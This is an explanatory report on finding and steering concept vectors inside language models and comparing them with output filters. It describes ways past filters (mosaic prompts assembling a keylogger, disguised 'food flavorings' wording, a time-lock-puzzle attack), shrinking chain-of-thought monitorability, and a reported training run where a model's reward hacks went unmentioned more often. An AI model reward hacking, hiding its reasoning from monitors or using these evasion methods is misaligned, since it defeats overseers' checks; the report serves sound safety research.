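# Detecting and Steering Concepts Inside Language Models for Long-Term Control

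## What a concept inside a language model is, and what long-term control would require

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to things a person would recognise, such as the text being in French, a request being harmful, or a statement being false. Researchers can build detectors that measure some of these patterns while the model runs. They can also alter the patterns to change what the model writes, which is called steering.

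Both techniques act inside the model, whereas the more familiar safeguard, an output filter, checks the model's text and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. They are appealing because one change to a concept might affect a whole class of behaviour, including cases nobody listed in advance. Whether it does, and for how long, depends on what a "concept" inside a network is.

### From text to activations

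A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The list may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model).

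Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. For example, in "The boys who saw the dog are", the information that "boys" is plural has to reach the position where the model predicts "are". The other part, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

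The weights are the numbers that determine how a model's layers process an input. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are the vectors that the layers compute, and they differ with every input.

A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. If h₀ is a token's starting vector, and a and m are what the attention and MLP parts of each layer add, the activation after three layers is

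h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

The formula leaves out a rescaling step that real models apply. The stream is a channel through which layers communicate, and does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components remove information by reading it and writing its negative back to the stream.

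This additive structure makes steering possible. A researcher who adds a vector to the stream at layer 15 does what any layer does, so later layers process that vector along with everything else and may therefore cancel it.

### Concept vectors

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. For example, "financial institution" is a concept, and the rest of the sentence determines whether the word "bank" expresses it. The definition also covers concepts that people have no name for, but work on detection and steering mostly leaves those aside. This work belongs to what *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls concept-based interpretability, in which researchers propose a concept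 and then look for something in the network that corresponds to it. In reverse engineering, the opposite approach, researchers first take the network apart and then try to work out what each piece does.

A single neuron is one entry in the list of numbers, and it tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are particular mixtures of all the entries. A concept vector is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept at one layer. The simplest way to find one is to take the average activation on examples that show the concept and subtract the average on examples that do not.

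Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions, and the concept vector for "French" is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product of an activation with v measures how far the activation points along v. It is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products.

| Activation | Dot product with v | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 | 5 |
| (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 | 2 |
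| (4, −3) | 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 4 | −5 |

The activation (4, −3) has the same length as (3, 4), but its reading is zero because it is at a right angle to v. A basic detector computes this reading and raises a flag when it exceeds a threshold.

Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation to change its reading. With a steering strength of 3, adding 3 × v to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4) and raises the reading from 2 to 5. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along v. Subtracting 2 × v from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is zero.

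Suppose a second concept, "formal", has the vector (1, 0). Before steering, the activation (2, 1) scored 2 on this concept. After steering, it scores 3.8, though nobody meant to make the text more formal. When two concept vectors are not perpendicular, they interfere with each other, so steering along one also changes the score on the other. Real models have far more than two dimensions, and in such large spaces even randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular. But models may also represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, and then their vectors cannot all be exactly perpendicular, so some interference is unavoidable.

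*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training does not determine which concept vectors are perpendicular. A model's next-word probabilities depend only on products between its final activations and a stored vector for each word. Stretching the activations along one axis and shrinking the word vectors to match would change the angles between concept vectors but leave every probability the same. Park and colleagues proposed choosing the geometry so that concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman, are at right angles. Anyone who infers from an ordinary dot product that two concepts are independent is assuming a particular geometry, usually without noticing.

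### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models represent concepts as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. It is a hypothesis, and a loosely stated one. Park and colleagues separated three things people mean by it:

- The differences between matched pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all lie along one line.
- A linear detector can measure the concept.
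- Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They proved that these three coincide under their choice of geometry. However, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proof covers only the model's last layer. In experiments, the clearest directions and the most effective steering occur in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

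The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some represent numbers in addition problems as a spiral. The weak version is that some concepts are directions. Plenty of evidence supports it, including results for sentiment, refusal, truthfulness and political leaning, but it is nearly impossible to refute because any counterexample can count as one of the concepts that aren't directions.

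The accuracy of a linear detector can depend on how the concept is described. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Linear detectors for "black piece" and "white piece" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but detectors for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent, because the model held the information in linear form under that description. Frequency in the training data also seems to matter. In two models that other researchers examined, a linear relation appeared for pairs that often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

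Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, concept and set of test texts. They also insist on separating the claim that a concept is readable in the activations from the claim that the model uses that information to produce its output. The literature often conflates the two. A detector requires only the first claim to be true, but steering requires the second, which even a highly accurate detector does not prove. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. This seems right, and it means that control requires a separate check for every new concept and every new model.

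The idea is older than today's chatbots. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors support a kind of arithmetic, in which subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". Researchers soon doubted how far this generalised; one well-known set of word vectors solved 75 percent of analogies on one test but under 30 percent on a larger one. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues extended the approach to image classifiers with "concept activation vectors". They trained a linear classifier to tell the activations for striped images from those for random images, took the direction perpendicular to its boundary, and measured how strongly a step in that direction raised the network's score for "zebra". In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart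 and colleagues turned the method into a way of controlling generated text. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the scaled difference while the model continued a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Later in 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues grouped a range of such techniques under the name representation engineering, with honesty among their main examples. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues drew on more than 130 papers, over 100 of them from the preceding year. They found that reliability and performance on long texts and unfamiliar inputs, among other things, still had to improve before the methods were usable in practice.

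### Four tests of long-term control

Long-term control requires more than turning one hateful sentence into a loving one. The four tests below are this report's working definition of long-term control, not a standard from the literature. They apply separately to detecting a concept and to steering it, since a method may succeed at one and fail at the other.

Long-term control requires a concept vector to work in situations it was not built for, because a developer finds it with a particular set of examples and users will write prompts unlike them. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* that a vector learned in one context often fails in another, for instance when the prompts change style or come from a different dataset. They distinguish two causes. The vector may have picked up something that merely accompanied the concept in the examples, such as role-play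 phrasing if most of the harmful requests used it. More varied examples can help with that. Or the model may encode the concept differently in different contexts, in which case no single vector will capture all of it, however good the examples.

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations depend on everything said so far, so a direction that tracks a concept at the start may not track it later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers, then replayed scripted conversations to the model, including one about whether it was conscious. On questions related to the conversation, the readings reversed, and factual answers now scored as non-factual. Readings on general science questions stayed roughly steady, so a monitor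 tested only on those questions would have seemed reliable throughout. Steering along a direction also sometimes had opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. The reversal was stronger in the larger models of the family they studied and nearly absent in the smallest, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

Long-term control would require a concept's vector to keep representing that concept after further training. Developers keep adjusting models after release, and customers fine-tune them. Each round of training changes the weights, so the same text produces different activations, and a vector measured beforehand may no longer represent the same concept. The size of this change has to be measured by experiment. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tests whether a single direction separates reasoning tasks from factual recall, and whether it still does so after additional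 training. Later training can also alter controls that developers trained into the weights.

Long-term control requires a method that carries over to stronger successor models. A new model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions, in which case the old vector cannot be used in it. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers gather evidence about it. The procedure for finding the vector might still carry over, including the examples, the choice of layer and the checks. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for the view that separately trained models arrive at similar computational patterns, but weaker, more fragile support for the view that their internal representations converge. On that evidence, a developer should expect to search for each concept again in each new model. To meet the requirement,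 the search must keep succeeding as models grow more capable, and someone must be able to confirm that it has succeeded before the model goes into use.

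## What output filters do and what changes inside the model can add

An output filter reads only text, so developers don't have to search for each concept again in each new model. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all offer such filters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a detailed account of its own filter in 2025, including what it cost to run and how often it refused harmless requests.

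### How a text filter works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and a universal jailbreak does so for nearly every question in a subject. The subject here was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone without training would need many reliable answers in a row to make such a weapon, so a filter can be useful even if it occasionally misses one.

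The process starts with a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution. It lists in plain English what the filter should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked categories included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones included explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The allowed list keeps the filter from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

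A language model without safety training then wrote the training examples, which were requests in each category with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers added to these by translating them, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also had a model generate new attacks, and they added ordinary harmless requests and answers.

With these examples they fine-tuned two language models as classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer while the guarded model is still writing it, and after every token it computes a score for how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores after the first four tokens are 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.71. The system stops the answer at the fourth token. It can therefore show an answer as it is being written, but it cannot take back text it has already shown.

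A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positive rates under fixed limits, such as 5 percent on single questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The best-known results come from two different systems. One was a prototype that Anthropic invited outsiders to attack. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, for bounties of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that made it answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

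The later version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject, the false positive rate was about 1.74 percent. This suggests that a filter wrongly blocks more conversations as its policy covers more topics.

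### What a filter leaves untouched

A filter controls whether the user receives an answer, but it doesn't change the guarded model's weights or what the model tends to do in a given situation. In Anthropic's automated test, 86 percent of the jailbreaks worked on the same model without the filter.

An accident during the bounty programme showed this. One participant's report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a deployment fault that had delivered up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer. The model had continued writing after the flag. Similarly, anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without a filter.

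Much of what developers want to control also never appears in the text. Suppose an AI agent reports that "the backup finished without errors". The words are the same whether the report is true, mistaken or a lie, so a filter that reads only the words cannot tell which it is. Sycophancy is similar, since praise for a bad business plan breaks no content rule and is bad only compared with what an honest adviser would have said. Developers try to measure dishonesty inside the model with detectors, and to change it with steering before the model writes anything.

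A harmful project can also pass through a filter in pieces. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this a mosaic prompt. Their example is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. In three separate conversations, a user asks for:

- a company email that asks the recipient to download an attachment
- a function that saves keystrokes to a file
- a function that sends a file to a remote server

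A user can get forbidden content past an output filter by splitting it into requests that each have innocent uses, then assembling the answers. In principle, even a filter that allowed only the answers "yes" and "no" could leak a forbidden text, because a user could ask for it as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per conversation.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that mosaic prompts work only if the user already knows how the parts fit together. Methods that work inside the model add little protection against these prompts. If a conversation contains only a request to save keystrokes to a file, the model's activations may contain no trace of the larger plan either. Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from computer security, such as monitoring users and restricting who can access what.

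### The theoretical limits of filtering

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that filtering by meaning cannot work perfectly even on a single answer. They start with answers that contain computer code. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves in a forbidden way, so no filter can always tell malware from harmless code. The theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but antivirus software has long had trouble detecting malware, which suggests that the problem is hard on real computers too.

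Their second argument covers ordinary text of limited length. Suppose a forbidden text remains forbidden when someone rewrites it in a code that the recipient can undo. For any text the filter allows, such as a weather report, some code turns a forbidden recipe into exactly that text. If the model can apply any code a user describes, and the filter has no information about which code the user holds, then the weather report might be the recipe in code. The filter would have to block it and, by the same reasoning, every other text, so it can only allow everything or nothing.

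The proof assumes that the model follows any coding instruction without mistakes and that the filter reads only the answer. In practice, both assumptions can fail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used a simple version of the trick on Anthropic's earlier filter. They told the model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless on its own. The researchers replaced the filter's two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Attackers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50 percent more to run.

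Disguise also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74 percent on a set of hard science questions when asked normally, but 32 and 49 percent under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the answer. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not apply to filters that read both sides of a conversation. Mosaic prompts still work against such filters, and the argument from Rice's theorem still applies to them. But these are objections to perfect filtering, and a filter that stops 95 percent of attacks may still be well worth having.

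Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion through cryptography in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem, which concerns filters that read prompts, assumes that the filter has much less computing time than the model and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take anyone else a set amount of work to solve.

One such puzzle relies on repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks a starting number, and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The final number is the key to a hidden message. With n = 33, a starting number of 2 and t = 5, the sequence is

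2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 31 → 4

and the key is 4. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can take a shortcut. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, and this exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 12. Dividing 2¹² = 4096 by 33 also leaves 4. The shortcut saves nothing in this small example. When the primes are huge and t is very large, the maker still finds the key quickly, while everyone else has to do all the squarings one after another.

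The attack in the proof works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the key. The result looks like a string of random digits.
2. The attacker generates an ordinary-looking prompt with a simple language model. Such a model normally draws each token at random, but here the encrypted digits take the place of the random numbers.
3. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

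A filter without enough compute to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one. The theorem does not cover Anthropic's prototype, because the prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. Later versions used smaller classifiers to save money, which brings them closer to the situation the theorem describes.

A second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers. Such a filter can fail even with more computing time than the model if the harm in an answer is hard to assess. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

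The models in these proofs are contrived, since someone has to build a model that searches its prompts for hidden instructions. The theorems show that no filter can protect every possible model, but they do not measure how well filters protect the models that companies actually train. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires more than black-box access (access only to a model's inputs and outputs). That is a reason to study the inside of models, but the proofs do not show that looking inside would be enough. Glukhov and colleagues left methods that look inside the model out of their analysis, and doubted that anyone could easily guarantee that such methods are reliable.

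### Why text is becoming weaker evidence

In recent years, filters and other monitors have been able to read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which sometimes states a plan that the final answer conceals. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, a model can do only so much computation in a single step, so for hard problems it writes intermediate results into a scratchpad and reads them back. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring this reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in the approach but warns that the opportunity might be fragile.

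By late 2026, written reasoning was becoming a weaker basis for monitoring models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do more reasoning without writing it down as their initial training improves, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. The company expects monitoring based on written reasoning to become less reliable as models grow more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and wrote that some changes came faster than they had anticipated. In one test, a new OpenAI model solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the institute's findings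 by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Training can also remove evidence from the text while the behaviour continues. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small experimental run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning. Some of the model's solutions were reward hacks, which exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions themselves became more common. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate.

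This is only one small run, but it illustrates a general risk of controlling a model through its text. Training may teach the model to write differently without removing the behaviour. Reasoning that a model does not write down still passes through its activations, so a detector might detect it there. But training on a detector's score could teach a model to produce activations that the detector misses.

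### What filters do well

A developer can extend a text filter to a new threat by adding a rule to the policy, generating new examples and retraining the classifier, without changing the main model. People who know nothing about neural networks can read the policy and object to it, and testers can measure the classifier's errors separately from the model. Unlike a concept vector, the classifier can stay in place when a new model replaces the old one, though it needs testing on the new model's answers.

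Developers have also improved filters and other safeguards with practice. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, states that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The testers could still bypass every system they tested in some way. A company might therefore run a filter for years, retraining it as attacks change. Filters are "short-term" control only in the sense that they change one answer at a time.

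Some systems combine the two approaches. Cunningham and colleagues used a detector that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a text classifier. The system uses both scores to determine whether to block the answer. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal and used 3.5 percent as much computation as the earlier filter. Google uses detectors on the activations of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

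These systems take their evidence from inside the model, but they still act as filters because they leave the model's dispositions unchanged. A developer also has to retrain the detector for each new model. Steering and weight changes, by contrast, alter how the model produces its answer.

| | Text filter | Run-time steering | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it reads** | Prompts, answers and sometimes written reasoning | Often nothing, because it makes the same change for every input; some versions use a detector first | Training examples, before the model goes into use |
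| **What it changes** | Whether the user receives an answer | Activations while the model runs; the weights stay the same | The weights, and through them all later answers |
| **What it costs** | Refusals of harmless requests and extra computation (23.7 percent in the 2025 system of Sharma and colleagues) | Very little computation, but possible damage to answer quality and to other concepts | A training run and new tests, with little or no extra cost per answer; possible side effects |
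| **What breaks it** | Disguised text, split requests, harm that does not show in the text, or running the model without the filter | Contexts unlike the examples, shifts during a conversation, or a new model | Later fine-tuning, inputs unlike the training examples, or a new model |

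## Finding a concept from labelled examples

Researchers usually find a concept vector by comparing a model's activations on two sets of labelled texts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the concept.
2. Write a contrast set, in which examples that show the concept have matched counterparts that do not.
3. Run the model on every example and record its activations.
4. Choose which token position and which layer to read.
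5. Compute a vector that separates the two groups.

The last step is a short calculation, and the choice of examples often matters more than the choice of formula.

### Defining the concept and writing the examples

A definition has to settle cases that the everyday word leaves open. Suppose a user asks a model to play a flat-earther, and it replies that the Earth is flat. The reply fits the character's beliefs but contradicts what the model says as an assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie, because the user reads the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for producing it. The paper measures lies against the model's default belief, which is the answer it gives consistently as a plain assistant with no incentive to lie. Someone who only wanted to catch deliberate deception would label this reply harmless role-play,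 and could get a different vector from the same texts.

The simplest contrast set is two piles of prompts. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives the example of 100 prompts that clearly relate to conspiracies and 100 that do not. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, used a more structured protocol from earlier work on "persona vectors". A person writes a definition of the concept, and a language model turns it into 5 pairs of prompts and 100 questions. For sycophancy, one prompt in a pair might tell the model to agree with whatever the user believes, and the other might tell it to give a candid opinion. The model answers every question under both prompts of every pair. For prompt pair p and question q, the difference at one layer is

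d(p, q) = h⁺(p, q) − h⁻(p, q)

where h⁺ is the activation under the prompt that asks for the concept and h⁻ is the activation under its opposite. This gives 5 × 100 = 500 differences per layer, and their average is the concept vector. Each question appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its subject matter largely cancels out. Using five prompt pairs makes the result depend less on the wording of any one of them.

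Someone also has to check the labels. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) used a collection with about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, and reports that about 72 percent of the pairs for exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system) originally had their labels reversed. If every correctly labelled pair contributed the same difference d, and every reversed pair contributed −d, the average would have been 0.28d − 0.72d = −0.44d. The vector would have pointed away from the concept, and an attempt to steer towards exfiltration would have reduced it. Language models had written all the pairs, so the vectors could also reflect how such models write about a contrast rather than the concept itself.

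### Choosing the token and the layer

A 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,600 activations, 50 at each layer, but the formulas below use only one per layer for each example.

One common choice is the activation at the last token of the prompt. By then, attention has been able to bring in information from the whole prompt, and the model has not yet written anything. The other is the average activation over all the response tokens, which captures the concept as the model expresses it and smooths out the effect of individual words. Robertson and colleagues recorded both and used the response averages for steering because they gave better vectors. The last prompt token was more useful for finding promising layers. It is also the natural choice for a detector that has to assess a request before the model answers.

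To compare layers, they took the 500 differences from the last prompt token, scaled each to length 1, and calculated the average dot product over all 124,750 possible pairs:

alignment = average of dᵢ · dⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j

The alignment is 1 if all the differences point the same way and close to 0 if their directions are unrelated. For example, the differences (2, 0) and (4, 0) have an alignment of 1, while (2, −2) and (4, 2) have an alignment of 0.32. Steering was much more likely to be effective at layers with high alignment, and these layers varied from concept to concept. Much of the earlier work used the same layer for every concept, so some of its failures may have come from reading the wrong layer. When alignment was used to narrow the search, getting close to the best steering result took about 40 percent fewer trials.

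For some concepts, the differences point in similar directions within one question but in different directions from one question to the next, so their average suits few questions well. Robertson and colleagues call this property granularity and can measure it before steering. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have worse results even with the best steering they could find (a correlation of −0.46). A developer can use high granularity as an early warning that a single vector may not be enough.

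### Three simple formulas

**Difference in means**, the simplest method, subtracts the other texts' average activation from the concept texts' average:

v = (1/n₁) Σ h⁺ − (1/n₀) Σ h⁻

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of texts in the two groups. Suppose the concept is "harmful request" and the activations have two dimensions. Two harmful requests have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference is (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Along this direction, the readings are 3 and 5 for the harmful requests and 1 for both harmless ones. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the average readings of 4 and 1, sorts all four texts correctly.

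The halfway point is only a starting value for the threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, so a developer has to reset it on the kind of text the detector will be used on.

**Logistic regression** trains a classifier. It looks for a vector w and a number b such that

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

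is close to 1 for texts that show the concept and close to 0 for the rest. Training minimises the sum of −log p over the concept texts and −log(1 − p) over the others, usually with a penalty that keeps the entries of w small. The probability p is exactly one half where w · h + b = 0. This equation describes a flat boundary between the two groups, and w is perpendicular to it. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) lists w as one of three standard choices for the steering vector. Difference in means uses only the two averages, whereas logistic regression also takes account of how the individual examples are spread out. It can therefore separate groups that overlap along the line between their averages, but it can also exploit any small cue that happens to distinguish them.

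**Principal components analysis** starts from differences between pairs, like the 500 above. It finds the direction of length 1 along which these differences are largest overall, which is the v that maximises

Σ (dᵢ · v)²

In the example, pairing (3, 1) with (1, 1) and (5, 3) with (1, 3) gives the differences (2, 0) and (4, 0), and principal components analysis again gives (1, 0). Swapping the two harmless texts changes the differences to (2, −2) and (4, 2) and the result to about (0.96, 0.29). Difference in means gives the same vector for either pairing. Principal components analysis also does not determine the sign, since v and −v fit equally well. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) therefore chooses the sign that makes readings rise with the labels.

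### Recursive Feature Machines

These formulas all work with straight lines and flat boundaries. A Recursive Feature Machine first fits a nonlinear predictor, then finds the direction that most affects its predictions. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to language models in a February 2026 study in *Science*, training a separate machine at each layer.

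The predictor uses kernel ridge regression, which scores a new activation by its similarity to the labelled examples. A kernel is a formula for similarity. In the version that Davarmanesh and colleagues write out, it is

K(x, z) = exp(−distance(x, z) / L)

This equals 1 when two activations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the number L. The prediction for a new activation x is a weighted sum of its similarities to the examples x₁ to xₙ:

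f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x)

The exact solution for the weights is α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities between all pairs of examples, y is the list of labels (1 for the concept and 0 otherwise), and I is the identity matrix. The "ridge" is the number λ, which keeps the weights small so that the predictor fits less of the noise in the examples.

The next step measures what the predictions depend on. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the prediction changes as each entry of x increases. Multiplying every entry of the gradient by every other gives a square table, the outer product, and averaging these tables over the examples gives the average gradient outer product:

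M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Suppose the gradients at two examples are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their outer products are

| | First example | Second example | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 9, 3 | 9, −3 | 9, 0 |
| **Second row** | 3, 1 | −3, 1 | 0, 1 |

The average table shows that the predictions depend mainly on the first entry of the activation. Its top eigenvector, (1, 0), is the direction along which the predictions change most, measured by the average squared change. The changes are squared so that an entry still counts if it raises the prediction in some texts and lowers it in others. In a plain average of the gradients, those opposite effects could cancel out.

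The method is recursive because M then changes how the kernel measures distance:

distance(x, z) = √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z))

With the table above, two activations that differ by 1 in the first entry are 3 apart, and two that differ by 1 in the second are 1 apart. The machine fits a new predictor with these distances, computes a new M, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. The top eigenvector of the final M is the concept vector for that layer, with its sign again chosen to match the labels.

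To build a detector, Beaglehole and colleagues measured the activation along the concept vector at every layer, then trained a small model on labelled examples to weight these scores. This meant they didn't have to pick a single best layer. In their tests, these detectors were more accurate than the same language model was when asked for a judgement. For steering, they added each layer's vector at that layer.

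According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept's patterns and steering with them took less than a minute on one Nvidia A100 processor and required fewer than 500 training examples. The team did this for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. This speed makes it practical to repeat the search for each new model, as long as someone keeps the examples. But the search requires access to the model's activations, and the researchers could not test it on closed commercial models such as Claude.

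### Choosing tokens by attention

The work on the 512 concepts used the activation at the same fixed token in every example. In a follow-up that shares an author with the *Science* study, Davarmanesh and colleagues found that this choice could make a concept look impossible to steer. Their contrast set consists of prompts for the model's thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half the prompts begin with a prefix, which is an extra instruction such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage.

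In the Llama models they tested, every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the model's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. In the smallest model, they could steer about 75 percent of the fears by reading the opening marker, and 10 percent by reading the closing marker. The closing marker worked better for moods. Since this model has 32 layers, there are 4³² ways to choose one of the four tokens at each layer, far too many to test.

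Instead, they used the model's attention to choose a token at each layer. A token distributes weights that add up to 1 over itself and earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. For each of the four candidates, the researchers added up its weights on the prefix and took the highest total over all the prompts as its score. They then used the candidate with the highest score at that layer. With tokens chosen this way, plain difference in means steered nearly as many concepts as the Recursive Feature Machine (74 against 78 percent). Much of the earlier difficulty had therefore come from reading the wrong token.

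Davarmanesh and colleagues also used attention to grade the labels. A prefix telling the model to play someone who is afraid of snakes should matter a lot for the question "What is your greatest fear?" and very little for "What color is the sky?". An ordinary label is 1 in both cases. They replaced it with the share of the chosen token's attention that went to the prefix, which might be 0.6 for the first question and 0.1 for the second. Regression methods can use graded labels directly, but difference in means and principal component analysis, in their usual form, cannot.

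To find the most relevant layers, they shuffled the attention weights 500 times and checked how often the shuffled weight on the prefix matched or exceeded the real one. Layers where this rarely happened gave the prefix more attention than expected by chance. These were mostly the middle layers in the smallest Llama model, but the larger models showed other patterns, so a rule of thumb from a small model may fail on larger ones.

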